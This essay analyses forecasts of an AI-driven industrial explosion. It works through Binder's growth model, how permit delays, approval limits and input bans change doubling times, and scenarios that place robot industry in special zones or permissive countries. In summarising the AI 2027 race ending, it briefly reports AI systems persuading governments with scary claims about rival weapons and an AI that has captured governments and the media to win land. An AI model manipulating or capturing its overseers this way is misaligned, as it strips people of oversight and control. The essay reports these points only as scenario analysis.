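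Precast concrete still needs about two weeks to cure. Advanced chips take about 90 days to produce today, and Binder expects AI to cut this to roughly a third. A finished plant may also need commissioning, a period of testing and adjustment before normal production. Binder includes commissioning for 19 industries, among them chip factories, refineries, cement works and mines, and also assumes AI cuts it to about a third. He doesn't reduce it to zero because furnace linings have to harden and chemical catalysts have to reach working condition.

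Binder excludes order backlogs as well as regulatory time. For a power transformer, he counts the roughly three months it takes to make one, though buyers may wait years because other customers are ahead of them. This is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, because an economy with the right mix of industries has enough transformer factories. In the early years of an industrial explosion, though, demand could easily grow faster than factory capacity, lengthening the backlogs.

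Regulatory time is harder to exclude on the same grounds. Companies can shorten the queue for transformers by building more transformer factories, but they cannot open another planning office. With AI, a developer might prepare an environmental assessment in hours, and officials might check it the same day. But the law requires other waits. A public consultation lasts as long as the statute provides, and an ecologist surveying nesting birds must wait for the nesting season. To bring regulatory time to zero, governments would have to change these laws as well as process applications faster.

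The estimate of four to eight months also depends on two less visible changes to the cost of regulation. First, Binder removes the equipment and services that companies need only because they employ people, such as offices, locker rooms, driver's cabs, payroll systems and part of the spending on lawyers and accountants. With regulatory time at zero, this change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year and a doubling time of nine and a half months. The cut makes sense for a plant with no workers, where rules that protect workers would serve no purpose, but it assumes that governments would stop enforcing those rules there.

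Second, Binder lets industries return to older production methods. A computer program compares 97 goods across American input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and selects the cheapest method for each. For heavy industrial goods, the selected methods mostly come from the oldest tables. Binder explains that older plants used more workers and less machinery, which becomes an advantage once robots make labour cheap. However, the plants of 1947 and 1963 operated before the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the federal workplace safety law of 1970, so using their methods in the model also means using their pollution controls.

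If the program compares only the goods that Binder can measure most reliably, in tonnes or units of energy, the growth rate rises from 0.88 to 1.12. With all 97 goods and his other improvements, it rises to between 1.69 and 1.84. The saving on machinery probably accounts for most of this increase, but Binder doesn't separate it from the saving on pollution equipment. A country that kept its present environmental standards would get less than the full gain.

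### What the 2017 tables already contain

The tables in Part 1 record production under US law as it stood in 2017, so they already include much of the cost of compliance, even the cost of replacing worn-out filters. Nobody can separate the legal costs from the totals, partly because the capital figures cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, and each of the 398 industries is given the average of its group.

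Binder replaces all wages in the tables with spending on robots and computing. Those wages include the pay of a company's own safety inspectors, so the model still includes the cost of inspections but assumes that no human is needed to carry them out. Where the law requires a person's signature, this in effect assumes that the requirement has been waived.

Taxes have no direct effect on the calculated self-reproduction rate. The official accounts record taxes on production, but the growth equation includes only physical goods and services. A pollution tax that cost companies billions would leave the rate unchanged unless it led them to use different equipment.

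The tables show very little of the time companies spend waiting, because waiting appears in them only as interest. Binder corrects for this by adding construction lags, but the correction covers only the lags he includes.

Binder's model doesn't include approvals as an input. When its economy doubles, each industry buys twice as much steel, electricity and legal advice, and the equation requires other industries to supply them. Companies don't buy planning decisions from another industry, so the equation doesn't require the number of decisions to double. The model in effect assumes that authorities approve as many projects as the economy can build.

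The data also come only from plants that received permission, so they leave out any refinery that a county refused to allow. Companies presumably build first where approval is easiest, and may face more opposition at their tenth site than at their first. Binder allows for a similar effect in mining, where companies need more capital as they use up the best ore, but not for factory sites. Some rules also tighten as industry grows. If a region limits its total air pollution, each of ten factories has to be cleaner than a single factory would.

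Comparing countries gives some idea of how much compliance costs matter. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labour at normal operating hours. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose results he considers unreliable, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year), with the United States at 0.54.

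Germany and France are at opposite ends of the range, even though both apply European Union environmental law. Differences in industries and statistics therefore seem to matter more than differences in regulation. The comparison also suggests that ordinary compliance costs in rich countries are compatible with a doubling time of one to two years. It doesn't show the effect of permit times, because the foreign tables omit them, as the American ones do.

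### Annual doubling under "heavy regulation"

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) introduces an interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast and gives the headline result as "roughly annual doubling, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The summary doesn't define heavy regulation or give a growth rate for it. Binder's published calculations support the claim much better for some kinds of regulation than for others.

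The calculations support it best if heavy regulation means compliance costs like those in rich countries today. The American tables already include most of these costs and still give a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run around the clock and people consume nothing. If people consume a little under half of output, doubling takes about two years, whether or not regulation gets heavier.

The claim also holds fairly well for rules that make robots and AI more expensive. Binder tests a case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. He includes it because the costs are uncertain, but strict safety standards could have the same effect. Before accounting for mining costs and building lags, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth continues because robots and computers are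 a small part of the capital in this economy.

Rules that made all equipment more expensive would slow growth more. In the two-industry example, a 50 per cent increase in the machines that every plant needs would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2 years. That would be an extreme increase for environmental and safety rules to cause, and it would come on top of the compliance costs already in the data.

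Binder may also mean that better production methods leave room for regulation. If industry could otherwise double every four to eight months, rules that halved the growth rate would lengthen the doubling time to eight to 16 months, which is still roughly annual. But the four-to-eight-month estimate assumes no regulatory time and includes recipes from before modern environmental law, so restoring the rules that Binder left out would use up some of that room.

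The published results give less support if heavy regulation means long waits. The headline rates include no permit time, and the closest evidence comes from separate calculations in which Binder lengthens the construction lag. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which is a fair criticism where permits are concerned.

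Binder's method cannot represent an approval limit, because it solves for a constant growth rate and growth under such a limit does not compound.

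## How much legal delay changes the doubling time

Binder's test of construction time in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is also close to a test of legal delay. He lengthens the average lag between committing materials to new capital and getting output from it, then recalculates the growth rate. The calculation is the same whether a half-built factory stands idle because concrete is setting or because a judge has stopped the work, so the results also apply to legal delays, as long as they tie up the same capital.

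### Longer lags in Binder's calculation

The rates below are for plants that run round the clock, in an economy that pays for robots and computing and reinvests all its output. They leave out the rising cost of mining.

| Average lag on structures | Growth rate, no equipment lag | Doubling time | Growth rate, half-year equipment lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
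| Half a year | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| One year | 0.60 | 1.2 years | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Two years | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

Builders bring in materials gradually, so a one-year lag corresponds to roughly two years of construction, and a two-year lag to roughly four. A two-year lag on structures cuts the growth rate by more than a third but adds only about half a year to the doubling time.

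The effect is this small partly because structures are only about half of the capital in this economy. Companies can order machines later, so the machines don't sit idle during construction. A law that delays both structures and machines lengthens the doubling time more than planning law alone, as the right-hand columns show.

The cost of a delay also falls as growth slows. Binder treats a lag as an extra cost. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, capital that starts work today grows to 2.2 times its size in a year, so a building with a one-year lag in effect costs 2.2 times its price. That extra cost slows growth, and at 0.60 a year the cost multiplier is only 1.8. Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the multiplier are consistent.

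Binder's fast scenario gives each industry its own lag but includes no regulatory time. With production methods unchanged, the growth rate in this scenario is 0.68, compared with 0.79 if there were no lags. Physical delays alone therefore lengthen the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year.

Binder also uses lags that reflect how long industries take to build today. The fast scenario speeds up construction and shipping as well as permitting, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure the effect of law alone. To isolate that effect, a modeller would have to change only the permit times, and Binder doesn't report a run that does this.

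### The first doubling

The growth rates above apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Shifting today's economy to that mix takes several years, and delay matters much more during this transition. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities are slow to expand. He applies the same lag to all new capital.

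| Average lag on new capital | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling | First doubling at a 30 per cent savings rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half a year | 4.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.3 years |
| One year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |

The middle columns are for the highest savings rate he tests. A one-year lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling but 0.8 years to the second.

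Delay lengthens the first doubling more than later ones because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal. Companies must first expand the factories that make machine tools, then use the tools to equip steelworks and heavy workshops, and then use the steel and machinery to build power stations. Each stage waits for the previous one, so a one-year delay occurs several times before the extra electricity arrives. Once the economy has the right mix, all the stages run at the same time.

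Binder's essay for general readers estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These estimates roughly match the results for a half-year lag, so they already include a short delay. That delay leaves little time for permits, since Binder considers half a year reasonable for an economy with quick, continuous construction.

He finds that the time to the first doubling rises roughly in line with the lag. If that continued beyond the one-year lag in the table, a two-year lag would put the first doubling at about nine years. Power generation and metals are among the industries that need to expand most in these years, and their sites often need several environmental permits, so the legal wait would affect the slowest part of the transition.

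### A formula for the effect of waiting

Binder uses a one-industry economy to explain why lags matter more when growth is fast. Suppose capital *K* produces new capital worth *rK* a year, and nothing wears out. If the new capital starts work at once, the economy grows at rate *r*. With a lag of *L* years, the capital that starts work today is what the economy produced *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller.

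An economy growing steadily at rate *g* was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gL*) at that time. New capital therefore arrives at a rate of *rKe*^(−*gL*), which must equal *gK*. Dividing by *K* and rearranging gives

*g* × *e*^(*gL*) = *r*

The equation has no simple solution for *g*, but trial and error works. If *r* is 0.79 and the wait is one year, a growth rate of 0.486 fits, because *e*^0.486 is 1.626 and 0.486 times 1.626 is 0.79. The doubling time is then 0.693/0.486, or 1.4 years.

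The figures in the next table, which Binder doesn't publish, come from putting his no-lag growth rate of 0.79 into the formula and two variations of it.

| Wait | All capital waits, nothing wears out | All capital waits, a tenth wears out each year | Only a twentieth of the cost waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| One year | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
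| Two years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Five years | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Ten years | 4.3 years | 5.2 years | 2.1 years |

The formula agrees well with the full model in cases that both cover. For a half-year wait on all capital, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59, and Binder's calculation with 398 industries gives 0.58.

In the column where nothing wears out, the first year of waiting adds more than half a year to the doubling time, but each year between the fifth and the tenth adds less than a third of a year. The effect shrinks because each year of waiting loses the growth that would otherwise have happened in that year, and long waits have already slowed growth. Once growth has fallen to 0.16 a year, another year of waiting loses about 17 per cent growth on the capital involved, compared with 120 per cent in the original economy.

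Even so, long waits would leave an unusual amount of capital idle. For every dollar of capital in use, a one-year wait leaves 63 cents idle and a ten-year wait leaves nearly four dollars idle. With the ten-year wait, most of the economy's industrial equipment would not yet have run.

Better technology speeds up growth much less when waits are long. Suppose factories could copy themselves at a rate of 2 a year, the top of Binder's range for improved production methods, instead of 0.79. Without any wait, growth would be two and a half times as fast, with a doubling time of about four months. With a two-year wait, growth would be only 1.6 times as fast, and the doubling time would fall from 1.9 years to 1.2. When the wait is long compared with the doubling time, growth depends mainly on the length of the wait and only logarithmically on the productivity of capital.

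A wait lengthens the doubling time proportionally less in a slower-growing economy. If people consumed half of everything produced, *r* would fall to about 0.4 and the economy would double in 21 months without a wait. A one-year wait would add seven months, about as many as in the economy that reinvests everything, but to a much longer doubling time.

Wear makes long waits worse because replacements have to wait too. The wear column assumes capital is productive enough that the economy would still grow at 0.79 with no wait. In an economy growing at a steady rate, companies had to order today's replacements years ago, when the economy was smaller. For a one-year wait this hardly matters, but for a ten-year wait it adds almost a year to the doubling time. If the law lets owners replace worn-out machines without a new permit, the no-wear column applies instead.

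### Waiting before the money is spent

The formula exaggerates the effect of an ordinary permit because it assumes companies have already committed all the capital when the wait begins. A company waiting for planning permission can put most of its money and materials into another factory that already has permission.

The last column of the table assumes that a company commits a twentieth of the project's cost when it applies and the rest once it has the permit. A two-year wait then lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 12, compared with 22 months if the company commits all the capital when it applies. A ten-year wait still more than doubles the doubling time, because in a fast-growing economy even a small sum locked up for ten years means a lot of lost growth.

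Companies can achieve this only if they apply early enough, and for enough sites. An economy that doubles every year and faces a two-year wait needs four times as many sites in two years as it needs now, so companies have to apply for that many today. With the ten-year wait in the last column, they would have to apply for 28 times as many. They would also have to know what they were going to build. Many environmental permits cover a particular process with particular emissions, and if factory designs changed every few months, a permit for a two-year-old design might be little use.

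Companies can offset later waits for approval by filing early, but they can offset the first wait only by filing before the robots exist. Otherwise, the first wait delays the start of the explosion by its full length. It does not affect the growth rate afterward, as long as companies keep applying before they need approval.

In 2023 the US Congress gave federal agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year to finish a shorter environmental assessment. Federal law requires the full impact statement for projects with significant environmental effects. If every project waited exactly that long, the doubling time would be 0.9 to 1.0 years where companies had committed 5% of the cost, and 1.4 to 1.9 years where they had committed all of it. Most planning waits should be near the lower range.

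The whole wait can be longer than the official limits. Agencies can extend them, and the limits don't cover the company's own preparation or any lawsuit that follows. They also apply only to projects that need a federal decision, such as a permit, a grant or the use of federal land. A factory on private land may need no federal review but still has to meet state and county requirements.

### Stops after construction begins

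A court order or a missing grid connection can delay a project after most of the money has been spent. Suppose a building takes a year to construct and a judge halts the work for another year at the halfway point. The half of the materials already on site sits idle for an extra year, and the company can use the rest elsewhere. The average lag on structures therefore rises from half a year to a year. In Binder's table, with no equipment lag, this lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 years to 1.2.

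If a finished factory has no electricity, its machines sit idle as well as its building. With a half-year average lag on all capital, the one-industry formula gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. If every finished factory also has to wait a year for its electricity connection, the doubling time rises to 1.6 years. A planning delay of the same length would have a far smaller effect.

The doubling time also depends on which projects the law stops. Suppose lawsuits shut one new factory in ten, chosen roughly at random, for its first five years. The other nine keep producing and reinvesting, so the doubling time rises only from 0.88 years to 0.97.

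Suppose instead that a tenth of the cost of every factory goes on its power line, and that every line is delayed for five years after the company has paid for it. The average delay per dollar is again half a year, but no factory can open without its line. Even if companies time the rest of the construction to finish when the line does, the doubling time rises to 1.6 years. If they build the factories first and leave them idle for five years, it rises to 2.9 years.

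An average permit time can therefore be misleading. An economy could cope with a few very slow projects if others could take their place, but it would cope badly if the same delays were concentrated in something every factory needs, such as power lines, substations or mines.

### A limit on approvals

In a comment about computer chips, Binder (posting as djbinder) argues that an economy can compensate for longer lead times by producing more in the affected sector. If chips take three months to make, companies can keep more of them in production at once. The same reasoning applies to permits if authorities will consider any number of applications, but not if they approve only a fixed amount each year.

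If the authorities approve new capacity equal to 10 per cent of the initial capital stock every year, the stock doubles in 10 years, doubles again in another 20, and doubles a third time in another 40. Its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent after the first doubling and 2.5 per cent after the second.

The table compares this limit with the waits in the one-industry formula, assuming no wear. It also assumes that projects are already moving steadily through the waiting period. An economy that started a ten-year wait with nothing in progress would instead gain no capital for ten years. The table ignores shortages of land and fuel, which would matter before capital grew 2,700-fold.

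| Legal friction | Doubling time | Capital after ten years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 2,700 times |
| All capital waits one year | 1.4 years | 130 times |
| All capital waits two years | 1.9 years | 42 times |
| All capital waits five years | 2.9 years | 11 times |
| All capital waits ten years | 4.3 years | 5 times |
| Approvals fixed at 10 per cent of the initial stock a year | 10 years, then 20, then 40 | 2 times |

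Even an extraordinary law that imposed a ten-year wait on every piece of capital would allow more growth over a decade than this approval limit. After 30 years the gap would be much larger, with capital at about 120 times its initial level under the wait, compared with four times under the limit.

A limit on approvals slows growth further if replacing old structures also requires approval. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, structures typically wear out at 2 to 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the first doubling takes about 19 years instead of ten, and the stock can never exceed 3.3 times its initial size, because at that size replacements use all the approvals.

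Authorities could hire more staff or use AI to check applications. If they increased yearly approvals at a continuous rate of 10 per cent, the capital stock would double about every seven years. Over the long run, industry would grow as fast as approvals did, however fast factories could otherwise expand. Companies could weaken the effect of a limit on the number of projects by making each project larger, so a limit on total capacity, emissions or land would restrict growth more than a limit on permits.

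Few laws explicitly limit the number of approvals per year, and such a limit may first appear as a delay. Suppose a planning office can decide 100 applications a year, and the number it receives starts at 100 and doubles annually. It has no backlog after the first year, 100 undecided applications after the second and 400 after the third. After the fourth it has 1,100, which is 11 years of work. A growth model that used the first year's permit time would badly underestimate later delays. Companies that filed early to avoid the wait would only make the backlog build up sooner.

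### A ban on something every factory needs

The effect of a ban depends on whether industry can find a substitute for what is banned. Suppose a country forbids new power lines, and factories can get electricity only from the grid. Machine makers could grow for a while by using the grid's spare capacity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Federal Reserve data showing that American utilities run at 73 per cent of capacity. If the lines had similar slack, they could carry about 37 per cent more electricity.

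Factories could also outbid other users for electricity. If machine-building used a tenth of the supply and eventually took all of it, its output could grow tenfold, or a little over three doublings. In practice its share would have to stop rising much earlier, because homes and hospitals need power too. After that, production could grow only as fast as factories learned to use less electricity per unit of output.

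Companies would more likely build power stations next to their factories. The ban would then raise costs and slow growth without stopping it. The added cost could still be substantial, because a factory with its own supply needs its own backup equipment, which factories on a large grid can share.

Binder's mining figures give some idea of how widely such effects vary. He calculates how growth would slow if extraction needed more capital because companies had used up the best deposits. A law that closed those deposits and left poorer ones open would have a similar effect. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If it needed 20 times as much, the rate would fall to 0.23, a doubling time of three years. For copper, nickel, lead and zinc together, even a 20-fold increase would lower the rate only to 0.75.

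Copper also has a substitute in most electrical uses. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. In this model, a ban on new copper mines would have little effect on the doubling time, while a ban on new oil and gas wells could more than triple it unless the economy switched to other energy. These figures don't cover a ban on an essential input that has no substitute, in which case growth would not resume at any price.

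### Which forecasters tested delay

Of the forecasts of physical growth discussed so far, only Binder's reports how the doubling time changes as delays lengthen. His runs cover lags of up to two years on structures, half a year on equipment, and one year on all capital during the transition. He doesn't separate permit time from construction time, and he assumes that the delay ties up capital, which fits a halted building site better than a planning application.

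Forethought reports no comparable run. Its note keeps the growth rate of robots constant while robot technology stays the same, and it leaves out resource constraints for simplicity. Among the economy-wide models, Erdil and Besiroglu's version with gradual investment partly tests the effect of delay, and GATE does not include a mandatory wait for factories.

None of these forecasters reports a model run that limits factory approvals or bans a physical input such as power lines. Binder's transition model could include either with little change. It already searches for the fastest path that stays within each industry's capacity at every point in time, so a modeller could also cap the new capacity each industry may open in a year. Capping new power stations at the amount authorities approved last year would show how far other industries could grow before electricity limited them.

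## Scenarios that move growth to special zones or permissive countries

A forecaster who expects permits to slow factories can still predict fast growth by assuming the factories are built where those permits don't apply. *AI 2027* uses special zones inside ordinary countries, while Binder relies on countries whose governments allow what others forbid. In both scenarios, the fast-growing place trades with a slower-growing world, so other countries' laws still have some effect.

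### Zones that waive the rules

According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics who expect limits on both AI progress and automation predict gradual change over decades. *AI 2027* addresses the limits on AI progress with AI that improves its own software, and many of the limits on automation with special zones.

Special economic zones appear in both of the scenario's endings. In the race ending, American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own side that the other is building terrifying new weapons. To arm faster, both governments create networks of these zones in 2028, where AI plans production and officials waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come to build the factories, and an AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the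 year the zones make a million robots a month.

In the slowdown ending, the leading American company pauses to make its AI safer, yet the zones arrive sooner, with both countries announcing them in February 2028. *AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Projected output then reaches a million robots a month by mid-year, about six months earlier than in the race ending.

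Neither ending lists the rules that the zones suspend. "Red tape" might mean only planning permission, or it might include pollution limits and safety rules for construction workers. The timetable suggests a very broad waiver. If a developer began a federal environmental impact statement in mid-2028 and took the full two years that American law allows, the statement would be finished in mid-2030. By then, in the race ending, robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

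Converting car factories avoids some of this problem because the factories already have planning permission, pollution permits and a grid connection. A new product may require changes to those permits, but it would need far less permitting than a new site. The waiver matters more once companies run out of factories to convert.

The notes to *AI 2027* estimate that factory conversion would be about five times as fast as carmakers' switch to planes and tanks in the Second World War. They also cite, with heavy scepticism, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a very large data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. Neither comparison shows how much of the speed-up comes from better management and how much from looser rules.

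In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes the actual time shorter. *AI 2027* largely endorses Forethought's analysis, so it isn't independent support for the annual doubling estimate. It does add a check that compares a factory's weight with its output. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than eight months. But the check leaves out the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply the factory, which a self-copying economy would also have to copy.

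In the scenario, growth speeds up about 30-fold within a few years, cutting the doubling time from today's 20 years to seven or eight months.

*AI 2027* gives factories in the special zones a legal waiver, but some laws still apply outside the zones. In the race ending, new medicines pass through the US Food and Drug Administration faster than ever before, but still very slowly. In the slowdown ending, the agency has superintelligent assistants that help its officials work faster.

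The waiver lasts for political reasons. By late 2029 the zones in the race ending are overcrowded, so governments create more around the world. In 2030 the robot economy needs land where people live, and the AI that runs it easily gets permission because it has captured governments and the media. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is on its country's side, so the zones depend on the arms race instead. If an arms race would not make governments drop so many rules, the buildup would probably take longer.

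### Zones that confine growth

A year later, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, gave the zones nearly the opposite purpose in *AI 2040* (2026), also known as Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*.

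Under the plan's rules, quoted in the commentary *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries allow AI-run industry only inside special economic zones, which they monitor in much the same way as data centres. They also cap the growth of robot and computer production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots. Building that many would take more than six years at the production rate that the zones in the race ending reach by the end of 2028.

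The size of the cap is uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describe a twofold limit, or one doubling a year, though this may refer to a different quantity from the fourfold cap. If an economy could double at most once a year, a fourfold cap, which allows a doubling every six months, would not restrain it, and a twofold cap would only just begin to.

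Under either cap, the permitted amount compounds, unlike a fixed number of approvals a year, so the plan can restrict industry and still produce very fast growth. Rodriguez and Cox put economic growth at about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, a doubling time of just over 13 months.

The group has changed its forecast date for superintelligence and now recommends limits on the robot economy, but it still considers annual doubling possible. It gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

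### The argument that someone will allow it

Binder argues that growth would move to permissive places even without special zones or a superintelligent lobbyist. A fully automated economy needs little that is specific to one country, since robots replace the workforce and many countries have enough raw materials. If an American state banned the robots, companies would build in another state, which would collect the windfall. If the whole United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both countries agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and the AI to run them, and keep doing so, because any country that gave in would become vastly richer within a few years.

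The argument is strong because a ban fails if even one government allows an industrial explosion in any year. Suppose 20 countries could host a robot economy, and each has a 10 per cent chance of allowing one in a given year. If they decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one allows it that year.

However, governments may not decide independently. A frightening accident could turn many of them against robots at once, and a powerful country could put pressure on the rest. Within the United States, a company that moves to another state escapes local planning rules but not federal pollution and workplace law. *AI 2027* says in its notes that the White House can, among other favours, cut red tape and override state legislation for a leading AI firm.

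The windfall may also be smaller for the host than for the owners. A factory without workers brings no wages to the district, so the host gains mainly through taxes, land rents or public ownership. Companies that can build almost anywhere can bargain those payments down, and the neighbours still get the noise and pollution. But even a small tax on an economy that doubles every year soon yields a large revenue, which supports Binder's argument. He compares a fully automated state to a petrostate, whose rulers can fund themselves from oil and ignore their people. The rulers of an automated state might likewise accept the factories even if the neighbours objected.

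A military motive is harder to remove through negotiation. Binder argues that a small country with autonomous industry could field more firepower than a much more populous country without it. If governments believe this, some will allow robots even when they expect little tax revenue.

Even so, the argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would go. The first country to allow it may have a poor electricity grid, shallow ports or no machine-tool industry. To predict a doubling time, a forecaster has to account for conditions in that country, including delays elsewhere that affect it through trade.

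### What a zone buys from outside

Zones need electricity, ore, machine tools and chips, and few territories contain all four. In the early years of the *AI 2027* scenario, the robot economy depends on shipments from the human economy and on human mines. Trade speeds growth at that stage because the zones can buy existing goods instead of waiting for new plants.

That help may run out sooner than it appears. A zone with 1 per cent of world output and the mix of industries in Binder's fastest-growing economy would use about 16 times as much machinery as an economy of the same size with today's American mix. If the world made machinery in American proportions, the zone would use about 16 per cent of global machinery production. If it imported all its machinery, it would need the world's entire present production after fewer than three doublings. The real limit would probably come somewhat later,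 because China and several other countries make more machinery relative to the size of their economies than the United States does.

After that, outside suppliers have to build new plants under their own governments' permit rules, or the zone has to make the machinery itself. Delays at the suppliers slow the zone even if it has none of its own. In the two-industry economy of machines and steel, ignoring wear, a one-year halt at every new steelworks lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.4 years if the steelmakers have already paid for their equipment.

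Companies can move a machine-tool factory or a steelworks into the zone and build solar panels or gas turbines there, but they cannot move an ore deposit. A government could draw the zone around the mine, but the railway and the port may still lie outside it.

*AI 2027* predicts that by the time the robot economy outgrows existing mines, AI will have found new sites to mine and invented better extraction methods. It also suggests that robots could mine the seabed for rare minerals. Much of the seabed lies outside any country's territory, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives an international authority the power to license mining. The United States has never joined the convention, so an American zone might ignore the authority, though its trading partners might then refuse the minerals.

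A special zone that eliminated its own permit delays could still be short of processors for its robots. Although chips are a small part of the total cost, they are a large part of the risk. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips in 2027. Building a chip factory inside the zone would take a year or two even if no permits were required, and the zone would have to import most of the equipment.

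### How soon a small zone would matter

A permissive place that starts small takes years to affect the world economy, even if it doubles quickly. A zone with 1 per cent of world output has to grow 100-fold, or about 6.6 doublings, to match today's total.

| Zone's starting share of world output | Doublings needed to match today's total | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years |
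|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.01 per cent | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

The rest of the world would presumably keep growing too. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, a zone that started at 1 per cent of world output would match the rest of the world in about 7 years if its output doubled every year, or 14.5 years if it doubled every two years.

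One per cent is also a generous starting point. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so the zone would have to produce over a trillion dollars a year, as much as a medium-sized rich country. A new industrial park in a desert would produce far less at first, so it would start near the bottom of the table.

Outside investment can speed up a zone's early growth by letting it buy equipment it would otherwise have to make. The trillions of dollars in *AI 2027* would buy a great deal of equipment. But the money adds capacity only as fast as suppliers can deliver equipment, and investors have to trust the host government not to seize the factories.

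The same arithmetic makes large countries much more important than small ones. If the United States and China had equal industrial output and only one of them began doubling its output every year, it would produce about twice as much as the other after one year. Chinese competition, which Binder gives as an example, is therefore a more serious concern than his general point that every other country would also have to refuse. If a small country allowed this growth, the large ones would have several years to respond.

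### Export controls, treaties and threats

Large countries could respond by cutting off supplies. Binder mentions a recent precedent, in which the US government briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, because of the model's hacking abilities. Similar controls on robot software and advanced chips could leave a permissive country with little to build with.

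Some goods get past export controls, as machinery got past England's old export bans. The notes to *AI 2027* estimate that China would acquire chips equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, in the year to mid-2026, with 800,000 produced domestically, 450,000 smuggled and 250,000 imported legally. These are projections, but they show why a country with its own chip industry is hard to stop. The controls still slow China in the scenario. By August 2027 it has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, against 70 per cent for American companies, and its main AI project advances at half the American pace.

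Small permissive countries would be easier to stop than China because they usually don't make advanced chips. They could buy chips second-hand or through a friendly neighbour, but a robot economy that doubled every year would need twice as many each year as the year before, and shipments that large are hard to hide.

Plan A would try to close the remaining gaps with a treaty that begins with the United States and China and later takes in every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

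If those estimates are right, Binder overstates how hard it would be to police every other country, because inspectors could concentrate on chips and data centres. Factories would be even easier to find. His point that the temptation never fades is harder to answer. Plan A partly answers it by letting its members grow very fast, which gives them less reason to cheat. But if the limit is one doubling a year, a country that secretly doubled every six months would still double in size relative to the others each year. Under the plan, countries would also destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapsed, which would remove some of the reward for breaking it.

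Rivals may also threaten force. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI warns that an all-out race could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and Russia hints at countermeasures. American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent. The notes list chip deliveries and power supplies among the best targets because the Chinese development zone is well defended. Relying on outside suppliers therefore makes a zone vulnerable militarily as well as economically.

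Nuclear weapons protect a zone inside the United States or China better than one in a small country. Large rivals could also respond by waiving their own rules, as the United States and China both do in *AI 2027*, which would spread the explosion, as Binder expects. The competition argument therefore supports a forecast of eventual growth in the largest countries fairly well, but it gives less support to the idea that a small country could start the explosion while the others refused.

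### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such regimes could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

An authoritarian country could catch up with a democratic one that got AGI first without growing enormously faster. Suppose the two countries have equal industries when the democratic one gets AGI and begins doubling its industry every two years. The authoritarian one begins two years later and doubles its industry every year. It catches up two years after it begins.

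Forethought has suggested elsewhere that a willingness to ignore environmental rules could give authoritarian governments an advantage. These governments can also take land without a long dispute and stop judges from halting half-built factories. Their power over judges probably matters more, because a halt late in construction ties up far more capital than a delay before building starts.

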